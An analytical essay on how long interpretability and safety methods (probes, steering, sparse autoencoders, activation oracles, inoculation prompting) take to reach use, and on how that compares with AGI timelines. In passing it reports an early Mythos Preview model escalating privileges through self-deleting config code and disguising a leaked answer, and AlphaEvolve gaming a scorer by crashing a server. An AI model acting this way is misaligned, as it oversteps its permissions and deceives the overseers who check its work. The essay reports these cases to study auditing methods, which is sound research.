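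Sometimes a finding takes longer to become useful because nobody has applied an existing method to an existing problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison that used linear probes only as a baseline for a more elaborate method. The probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly. The researchers wrote that this surprised them and that they expected many immediate practical uses for probes in monitoring that takes little compute. Ten months later, Google reported using probes this way, in a paper by a team that included four of the eight researchers. This kind of delay is the easiest to shorten, since someone only has to try the existing method on the problem.

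### What the sceptics said

That forecast was successful, but it came when probes were already more than eight years old. Earlier predictions were mostly about interpretability as a whole, and the best-known ones were negative.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised nearly every argument for interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed the post and gave many of its claims a rough probability of having been right. The first three claims in the review's table all had probabilities between 30% and 70%.

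| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later comment | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the goal, a method other than interpretability would probably work better | Still basically right | Holds for tracing behaviour to training data, but not for cheap monitoring |
| Using interpretability to audit a model for deception is out of reach | Too strong, but other methods are much simpler | Anthropic uses it in audits, mostly alongside ordinary tests |
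| Steering may add little to prompting | Overconfident | Holds for ordinary control, but not for suppressing awareness of tests |
| Grad-CAM is pretty, but nobody in industry seems to use it | – | Still no documented use |

The claim about deception is the hardest to score. Segerie expected that if a company ever discovered deception in a language model, it would probably do so with ordinary prompting. The Sonnet 4.5 audit was useful, but it did not discover a deceptive model. The model's own remarks had already revealed that it recognised tests, and the auditors then used steering to measure how much this affected its behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stressed that the results did not suggest the model was secretly misaligned.

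By June 2026, interpretability played a larger part in these assessments. The Mythos 5 card states that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Ordinary tests can show the reckless actions but reveal less about what the model represents while taking them.

In a series that began in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Stephen Casper argued more narrowly that researchers mostly demonstrated interpretability tools on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and that engineers working on real alignment problems seldom used them. Casper wanted each tool compared with every other way of doing the same job, including methods that nobody calls interpretability. Casper expected saliency maps to do badly by this standard, because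 an engineer could find the same faults by checking how a model handles test inputs.

This has held up well for saliency maps and influence functions. Google's probes meet Casper's standard, since Kramár and colleagues compared them with language models doing the same job and found a large saving. Steering is harder to judge because the honeypot tests compared it with random features and no steering, but not with another way of making the model treat a situation as real.

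*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) was the assessment closest in time to the first steering audit. Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher who is optimistic about the field, wrote on 8 August that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to examine the model's activations.

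Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 audit about seven weeks later. Potts's statement was accurate when he made it, and he also recommended a serious long-term investment in interpretability, so the audit doesn't refute him. But it shows how little warning there was, since he was writing for a meeting that Anthropic had helped organise, when the company was probably already working on the audit or about to start.

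A more cautious sceptic in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* judged the research of the time far from useful, but thought it hard to be confident that a new field would fail, because methods can slowly become more powerful until they are useful. Probes roughly followed that path, but steering changed much less between 2023 and 2025 and became useful because the models changed.

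### The method that got the investment

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label, attracted more enthusiasm than any other method in 2023 and 2024. They did not turn out to be the most successful, which suggests that a method's promise is hard to judge in advance.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the original. A sparse autoencoder can use a longer list, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) explains, but nearly all the entries must be zero for any given input. A common training method minimises

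(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets the price of using features. Suppose a layer's two activations are (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could combine the first two at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. It could also use only the third at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The second option costs less, so training favours it, and a person has one feature to interpret instead of two.

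The penalty on feature strength also causes errors. With λ = 1, the third feature's total loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5, which reconstructs the activations as (2.7, 3.6). The feature is weaker, but the reconstruction is less accurate, and anyone who looks only at the features won't see what it misses.

Researchers hoped the features were the concepts a model really uses. Anthropic found interpretable features in a very small language model in October 2023 and in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study their basic science. Nanda, who leads the team, says it spent most of 2024 on them and learned little in the first half of the year, because it was improving reconstruction scores without asking what anyone could do with the result.

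Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's May 2024 paper would achieve, and scored them in *EIS XIII* (2024). The paper achieved all three things he considered likely, including examples that looked convincing to a human reader and a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task. It achieved none of the seven he considered unlikely, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. The paper's score was −0.74, and Casper concluded that it had fallen short of expectations.

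That score is the number of predictions that came true minus the number Casper expected. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, and three events happened. If the events were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven he considered unlikely would happen. The forecasts were good, but the result was slightly worse than they implied. A small prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, allowed another year and resolved to no.

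By October 2024 Casper had become more hopeful. Another prediction market gave a 63% chance that within a year someone would use sparse autoencoders on a practical task and beat the alternatives, and Casper thought this was too low. Several negative results followed within six months.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe was the best choice on only 14 tasks, and adding such probes to the available options slightly lowered overall performance. An extra option can lower performance because a method may score best by luck during selection and then do worse on new data. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, early results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, and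 then the advantage disappeared.

In their comparison, Smith and colleagues tested the more specific hope that a probe reading only a few meaningful features might work better on unfamiliar data, because it should have less chance to learn irrelevant details. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts contained a dangerous-looking request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters or find synonyms for its key words.

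Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on this unfamiliar data. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the probe needed.

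Smith and colleagues decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They argued that if the method were a major advance, it should have been easier to find tasks where it beat simpler methods, though they considered no single negative result decisive and stressed that the method had uses. Researchers are still diagnosing its faults. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests modified autoencoders and again includes probes on the full activations as a baseline.

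### Finding what nobody was looking for

Sparse autoencoders do better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. They produce a list of features that someone can search for surprises, without the labelled examples of a concept that a probe needs. Smith and colleagues used an autoencoder to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected the data before the main comparison, which made the test of probes fairer. They thought simpler methods might also have found the problem, given more time.

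In another exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. All three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded. Their methods included looking for features that were highly active on suspicious training data and getting the model to reveal the objective.

Anthropic relied on the same strength in September 2025, six months after Google DeepMind's decision. In its Sonnet 4.5 audit, it used autoencoder features to identify some of what had changed during training and to provide ten of the 14 steering vectors. If that counts as a documented use of sparse autoencoders, their lag was just under two years. However, Nanda credits the audit's success to the much simpler method of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, so the autoencoder may not have been necessary for steering.

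In April 2026 Anthropic used features to investigate two cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That explanation was plausible, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active while the model worked. These gave investigators a reason to doubt the comment, though they don't prove what the model intended.

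In the other case, the model had been told not to read certain records and came across the answer to its task in them while fixing an unrelated problem. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active after it saw the answer. It then submitted the leaked value with a widened margin of error, reasoning in writing that the margin should not look "implausibly tight". Anyone who read that reasoning could have caught the deception without an autoencoder, as Segerie would have expected. The features were mainly useful as evidence that the model had found the answer by accident.

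## Are these delays unusual, and are they getting shorter?

Nine years is fairly quick compared with software engineering and medicine, although studies in those fields mostly measured different intervals. There is only weak evidence that AI safety findings are now put to use sooner. Anthropic used a few methods in its audits within months of a related paper, but their development had begun earlier. And if a finding from 2025 takes nine years to become useful, that delay can't be measured until 2034.

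### Two different 17-year averages

In 1985, Redwine and Riddle published one of the first studies of how long software technologies take to mature. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) describes how they collected histories of ideas from the 1960s and 1970s, such as the Unix operating system, structured programming and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should). They divided each history into six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, exploration inside the originating group, exploration by outsiders, and popularisation.

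They measured from concept formulation, leaving out the basic research before it, to the point when the technology was ready for popularisation. This took 17 years on average, and ranged from 11 to 23. Popularisation came later, first to 40% of potential users and then to 70%. Pfleeger finds their definition of a technology imprecise because it covers processes, standards and products.

Medicine's 17-year figure is a different kind of estimate. Balas and Bohen added together the results of several studies to estimate the time from original research to implementation in practice. Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers and found that few were comparable and that only Balas and Bohen's used implementation in practice as its end point.

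The other papers in the review report very different delays, depending on what they measured. Contopoulos-Ioannidis started from highly cited medical papers and traced each intervention back to its first description, a median of 24 years earlier. Comroe and Dripps traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years. Mansfield put the time from academic research to commercialisation at seven years for manufactured products, including drugs. DiMasi timed only the period from clinical testing to marketing approval for American drugs, which alone took about eight years.

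| Subject | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software technologies (Redwine and Riddle) | Concept formulation | Ready for popularisation | 11 to 23 years, mean 17 |
| Health research (Balas and Bohen) | Original research | Implementation | 17 years |
| Medical interventions (Contopoulos-Ioannidis) | First description | Highly cited paper | Median 24 years |
| Manufactured products (Mansfield) | Academic research | Commercialisation | 7 years |
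| American drugs (DiMasi) | Clinical testing | Marketing approval | 7.5 to 8.2 years |
| Probing | First shown in neural networks | One developer relies on it | 9 years 3 months |
| Activation steering | First shown in neural networks | One developer relies on it | 2 years 4 months |

Mansfield's measure is the most comparable to the AI lags because it also runs from research to a first product. Probing took somewhat longer than his seven-year figure, and steering took much less time. The 17-year figures have later end points, so comparing them with the AI lags overstates AI's relative speed.

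For a rough comparison with Redwine and Riddle's figures, probing took ten years to go from the finding to routine use, which it reached in October 2026. If there are five leading developers, the two that use probing make up 40% of the possible users, a level that Redwine and Riddle's technologies reached only after their 17 years. Probing would then be faster than every software case they studied. But persuading two companies is much easier than persuading 40% of all programmers, and a company that builds the model, trains the probe and runs the chatbot doesn't need to persuade anyone outside it. AI safety methods also don't go through the years of trials that a drug needs.

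Hanney and colleagues proposed measuring delays in medicine by timing the intervals between dated milestones. This method would allow a fairer comparison between software and AI, because one can choose the same pair of milestones in both histories. Nobody seems to have done this yet. On the rough comparison available, the AI delays are not unusually long. Even the three unfinished cases, at nine to 13 years, would be ordinary for a software technology.

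### Asking questions about activations

The argument that these delays are getting shorter rests mostly on methods from 2025 and 2026. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers can type new questions to an oracle instead of training a separate probe for each one.

The researcher runs the model under study on a prompt and records some of its activations. The oracle is a copy of that model with extra training. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a row of question marks that serve as placeholders. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

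h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the software stretches it to the same length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). This is activation steering with the strength fixed in advance, used here to give a model information.

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. Training a model with 8 billion weights took only ten GPU-hours.

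One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles matched or beat the best competing method on three of four such tasks.

An oracle can score well and still reveal little that a person couldn't learn by reading the transcript. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone.

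### Turning activations into words and back

Anthropic used a tool it called an activation oracle in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The tool took one activation at a time and wrote a 256-token free-form description, rather than answering questions. Anthropic renamed it an activation verbaliser in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, to distinguish its training method from that of Karvonen and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the full method on 7 May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

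A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from the text alone. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the reconstructor returns (2.5, 3.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the average activation is (1, 3), guessing the average would give an error of 4 + 1 = 5. The text has therefore captured 1 − 0.5/5, or 90%, of what distinguishes this activation from the average.

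During training, the verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction. The method needs no labelled examples, because nobody has to know what the activation means. But the reward does not depend on the text being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. The share captured by the reconstruction began at 30% to 40% and rose to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced it, which suggests that the two models were not relying on a private code.

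In the Opus 4.6 audit, the descriptions helped researchers work out why an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. In one case, the verbaliser mentioned Russian well before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

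There is also some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model is doing. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The poem then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens. The method takes far more computation than a probe because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each token it examines. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find a model's hidden motive without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time without the method and 12% to 15% of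 the time with it.

### Did it really take weeks?

*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a forum post about the Mythos Preview system card, argues that outside research can now reach the most advanced models "within weeks of being shared". It dates the activation oracles paper to 17 December 2025 and Anthropic's paper on emotion vectors to 9 April 2026.

The emotion vectors cannot support the argument. The system card came out on 7 April, according to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, and it already cites the emotion paper. Either the post has the wrong date or the company used the method before publishing it. Either way, Anthropic developed the method and ran the audit itself, so it did not have to adopt a finding from outside.

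Activation oracles are a better example, because the first author worked at Truthful AI, a separate research group, and at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. The paper came out two months before the Opus 4.6 system card and less than four months before the one for Mythos Preview. Either card could count as the first documented use. In February Anthropic described its use of the method as an experiment, but reported applying it to the unexpected replies in Russian and to a case where Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. By April it was also using the oracles' descriptions to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

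Anthropic could begin its internal work before the December paper appeared, and it probably did. Four of the paper's authors worked at the company, and one of the models they studied was Claude Haiku 3.5, whose activations outsiders cannot see. The same four co-wrote the May paper. According to its acknowledgements, Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023. Outside testers had an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, just over five weeks after the December paper.

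The oracles paper was not the start of the idea either. It builds directly on work by Pan and colleagues in 2024, who had introduced the task of answering questions about activations and a way to train models for it. The choice of starting point changes the result a great deal:

| Starting point | Date | Time to first use (February to April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a similar design | 2023 | 2 to 3 years |
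| Pan and colleagues' question-answering method | 2024 | 1 to 2 years |
| Activation oracles paper | December 2025 | 2 to 4 months |
| Full description of Anthropic's method | May 2026 | 1 to 3 months before publication |

Counting from 2024 is most consistent with the dates for the five main findings, because researchers first publicly showed a model trained to answer open questions about activations that year. That makes the lag between one and just over two years, which is short, but close to the two years and four months for steering and much longer than a few weeks.

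The post's other explanation for the speed is more convincing. Fellowships brought researchers into contact with the companies, and many of those researchers later collaborated with or joined one. Software engineers saw the same thing decades ago. Pfleeger cites a comparison of ways to spread a new technology, in which personal contact between its developers and users was the most common and most effective. When the same people write the paper and carry out the audit, the last step can take very little time, but researchers without such contacts shouldn't expect that speed.

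### Telling a model to misbehave during training

The post also mentions inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues described in *Inoculation Prompting* (October 2025). Fine-tuning often teaches a model unwanted behaviour along with the intended skill. Their remedy is to add an instruction to the training examples that asks for that behaviour, and to remove the instruction when people use the model.

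In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

The likely reason is that training changes a model most when the model gave the right output a low probability. With the usual error measure, the push from an example is proportional to 1 minus that probability. If a model has a 1% chance of starting its answer in Spanish, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 96%, the push is proportional to only 0.04, which is about 25 times weaker. Training then does little to make the model speak Spanish in general, because the instruction already makes Spanish likely.

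The method also worked against emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that narrow bad training data can cause. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data almost eliminated this misbehaviour on three datasets. An instruction that resembled a working one but did not describe the bad behaviour had no such effect. This fits other researchers' earlier finding that insecure code did less damage when the training examples presented it as educational.

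Inoculation prompting is incomplete evidence that findings can become tools quickly. The post describes it as an effective answer to a problem that the companies could not ignore, but mentions no released model trained this way, so it gives no end date for measuring the delay.

There are also reasons not to hurry. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out wider misbehaviour in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) reported that the suppressed behaviour returned more often when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and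 its evidence is correlational. Still, a company that had adopted the method in its first month would have done so before most of this work existed.

Pfleeger describes how many software companies adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving how organisations develop software, well before anyone began to measure its effects. Others bought programming tools that soon disappeared from the market. All of these would count as fast successes in a table of delays.

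### 2,500 probe designs

AI could shorten the delays by doing some of the development work. The best example is from Google's work on probes for Gemini, where Kramár and colleagues gave a simple probe design to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. One run produced about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best result they thought possible.

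AlphaEvolve's final design had an overall error of 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the design the researchers chose and 3.53% for an ordinary probe of the starting type. When the researchers resampled their results, AlphaEvolve's design and the one they chose each had the lower error about half the time. AlphaEvolve also independently arrived at one of the researchers' main ideas, relying on the highest-scoring tokens.

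The search therefore did about as well as specialists at a task they had recently found difficult. How much time it saved is unclear, because Kramár and colleagues give no figure and describe a large overhead in preparing the search. Some early gains came from lucky random starts. In a related search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve learned to write prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success. People had to notice such faults, correct the scoring and start again.

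AI also did much of the routine work on natural language autoencoders. Besides using Opus 4.5 for the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check thousands of claims in the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. A few years earlier, people would have had to do most of this by hand.

These examples show that AI can speed up steps that a program can score. For probes, those steps took up only part of the last three years of a nine-year lag, and the longer wait was for models worth monitoring. Faster AI progress might shorten that wait too by producing dangerous models sooner, but that would hardly improve safety. The searches used models from 2025, so newer ones could probably do more of the development.

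### Recent findings can only look fast

Even if nothing had changed, recent findings would seem to reach use sooner. Suppose researchers publish ten useful findings every year, and that five always take one year to reach use and the other five always take nine. Someone who looks at the finished cases at the end of 2026 would see this:

| Year of the findings | In use by the end of 2026 | Average lag of those in use |
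|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 of 10 | 5 years |
| 2020 | 5 of 10 | 1 year |
| 2025 | 5 of 10 | 1 year |

The average lag appears to have fallen from five years to one only because the slow findings from 2020 and 2025 have not yet become usable tools. Statisticians call such cases censored. By December 2026, a finding from December 2025 could show a lag of at most one year, however slow such findings are.

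The same problem affects the five main histories. The two finished lags, for probing and steering, average just under six years. The other three are unfinished and have already lasted at least nine years and nine months, longer than either finished lag. The median of all five must therefore be at least nine years and nine months, however long the unfinished lags turn out to be. Leaving out the unfinished lags makes the typical delay look at least three years and 11 months shorter than it is.

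Medical researchers have encountered this too. In a study that Slote Morris and colleagues reviewed, Stern and Simes measured the time from ethical approval to publication. It ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 years for positive results and from 6.9 years to infinity for negative or inconclusive ones, presumably because so many of those studies were still unpublished when Stern and Simes stopped looking.

### Starting from the successes

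Choosing cases because they succeeded has a similar effect. Imagine 100 findings, of which five come into use after one year, 15 after nine years, and 80 never. A historian who starts from the tools in use and works backwards will find 20 cases with an average lag of seven years. That average is correct for those 20 but excludes the 80 that were never used, so a researcher with a new finding would be wrong to expect it to be useful in seven years.

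Several of the medical studies worked backwards in this way, including those by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Mansfield, and Comroe and Dripps. The forum post does too, starting with methods that appear in the Mythos Preview card and tracing them back to their publication dates. A method from December 2025 that no company ever used could not appear in such a list.

This problem affects the five main histories less, because three of the findings they trace have no documented use. But all five findings are among the best known in the field, and nobody has traced the many obscure ones that were never put to use. A complete list would probably include more failures and have a longer typical delay.

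Comparing old and new findings over the same length of time would remove the distortion from unfinished cases. None of the four findings from 2013 to 2017 had a documented use within three years, while activation steering, from 2023, did. This would be consistent with shorter delays, but the evidence is a single recent finding already known to have succeeded. A proper test would list the exploratory findings of 2022 and 2023, including forgotten ones, and count how many had a documented use within three years.

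## How likely is a new finding to be usable in time?

Forecasts from 2026 for the arrival of very capable AI range from next year to 2050. If we give equal weight to deadlines two, five and 14 years away, a finding that takes about nine years to become usable, as probes did, has a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. A finding that takes just over two years, as steering did, has a two-in-three chance.

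### A simple model

A finding is usable in time if

M + L < D

- M is the time from starting the project to publishing the finding.
- L is the finding's lag.
- D is the time left, counted from the start of the project to the event after which the tool would be too late.

If a finding takes a year to make and then takes as long as activation steering did to become a tool, about 2.3 years, the total is 3.3 years. That would meet a five-year deadline but not a two-year one.

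To compare projects, a funder also needs to know what each would be worth:

expected value = V × p × P(M + L < D)

V is the value of the tool if it is ready in time, and p is the chance that the finding ever becomes a tool. The last term is the chance that it does so before the deadline.

### Which event is the deadline?

One possible deadline is the arrival of AI that can automate AI research, because a company could then use a model it doesn't understand to build the next one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls such an AI a Superhuman AI Researcher and defines its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later deadline is the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

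The deadline can also be a single model release. A safeguard against helping cyber-attackers has to be ready when a company releases a model that could give them serious help. If that is the company's next model, only months may be left, and no new exploratory finding is likely to be usable in time.

Forecasts are hard to compare without definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence), so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) had a definition, which required AI to outperform a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

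The table includes that panel's forecast and several individual ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains the third and fourth in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the fifth in Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
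| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, as the panel defined it | Median 2050 |

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is even more worried about the near future. He sees about a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless companies slow down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

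Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of chips and data, and gives such a runaway process a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar divide. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that explosive growth would follow.

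### How much to trust the dates

Lifland and colleagues made the most systematic of the short forecasts. They compared several extrapolations with a simulation of how automation speeds up research. The biggest reason they changed their minds was a report in which METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

But their forecasts have changed a lot. In three months, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change. By November, the whole team expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

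Survey forecasts can change just as abruptly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. Wording also makes a large difference. When the 2023 question asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116.

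Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before much of the evidence that changed other forecasters' minds. Still, 18 months of results are weak evidence about whether progress will continue at this rate for another decade.

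### Three deadlines and three projects

This example uses deadlines of two, five and 14 years from December 2026, each weighted one third for illustration. The two-year deadline roughly matches Patel's forecast for AI research, and the 14-year deadline matches Erdil's median for full automation. The two findings have just been published, so M is zero, and the example assumes for now that every project eventually works.

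| Project | Time needed | 2-year deadline | 5-year deadline | 14-year deadline | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied project | 0.5 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 in 3 |
| Finding with a steering-like lag | 2.3 years | No | Yes | Yes | 2 in 3 |
| Finding with a probe-like lag | 9.25 years | No | No | Yes | 1 in 3 |

To be the better choice, the probe-like finding would have to be worth more than three times as much as the applied project, and the steering-like finding more than 1.5 times as much.

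If AI halved the probe-like lag to about 4.6 years, the finding would also meet the five-year deadline, and it would only need to be worth more than 1.5 times as much. A speedup that large is plausible but far from certain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem, but also that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

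Small changes can also reverse the result. The finding meets the five-year deadline only if the whole process becomes at least 1.85 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. At that speed the lag would be 5.4 years, slightly too long. Even a halved lag would miss the deadline if the finding took another six months to make.

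Nobody knows the lag of a new finding in advance either. If a finding were equally likely to resemble probing or steering, it would have a one in two chance of being usable in time, so it would have to be worth more than twice as much as the applied project to have the higher expected value. Probing's nine-year lag may also be too pessimistic an estimate for work on current models, because about six of those years were mostly spent waiting for language models worth monitoring, which now exist. A finding that needed only the remaining three years would meet two of the three deadlines.

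### Changing the weights

In the three-deadline example, only the 14-year deadline is long enough for the probe-like finding to become usable, so the result depends on that deadline's weight. Someone who gives the deadlines weights of 60%, 30% and 10% should choose the finding only if it would be worth more than ten times as much as the applied project. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, it would need to be worth more than twice as much.

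A smoother model avoids the sudden jumps between deadlines. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the median time left is m years, the chance of having more than t years is

P(D > t) = (1/2)^(t/m)

If the median is five years, a finding that takes 9.25 years to become usable has a (1/2)^1.85, or about 28%, chance of being usable in time. The last column of the table shows how many times as valuable the probe-like finding would have to be, compared with the applied project, for the two to be equally worth pursuing.

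| Median time left | Applied project in time | Steering-like finding in time | Probe-like finding in time | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 84% | 45% | 4% | 21 times |
| 5 years | 93% | 72% | 28% | 3.4 times |
| 14 years | 98% | 89% | 63% | 1.5 times |

The middle row roughly matches the result of the three-deadline example. If AI halved the probe-like lag, the values in the last column would fall to about 4.2, 1.8 and 1.2. Faster research therefore matters most when little time is left, but even then the slower project would need a large advantage.

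### Findings that never become tools

So far, we have assumed that every project eventually works. Of the five findings with detailed histories, two have a documented use. If a new finding had the same 40% chance of becoming a tool, the requirement in the three-deadline example would rise from 3 to 7.5 times the value of the applied project (3 ÷ 0.4). The five findings are famous, so 40% may be too high for a typical one. With a 20% chance, the requirement would be 15 times the value of the applied project.

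Applied projects also fail, so it would be unfair to compare a risky exploratory project with an applied one that is certain to work. If half of the applied projects produced nothing useful, the 7.5 would fall to 3.75.

An exploratory finding can still be worth many times as much as one applied project, because it can lead to several tools, as probing has. But someone assessing a proposal can't know whether a finding will be that widely useful, and V is much harder to estimate than any of the dates.

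### Late tools, trained people and old findings

In the model, a late tool has no value, although it might still help with later AI systems. If a late tool keeps a quarter of its value, the probe-like finding is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of what it would be worth if certain to be in time. The finding would then have to be worth more than twice as much as the applied project if it were in time, instead of more than three times as much.

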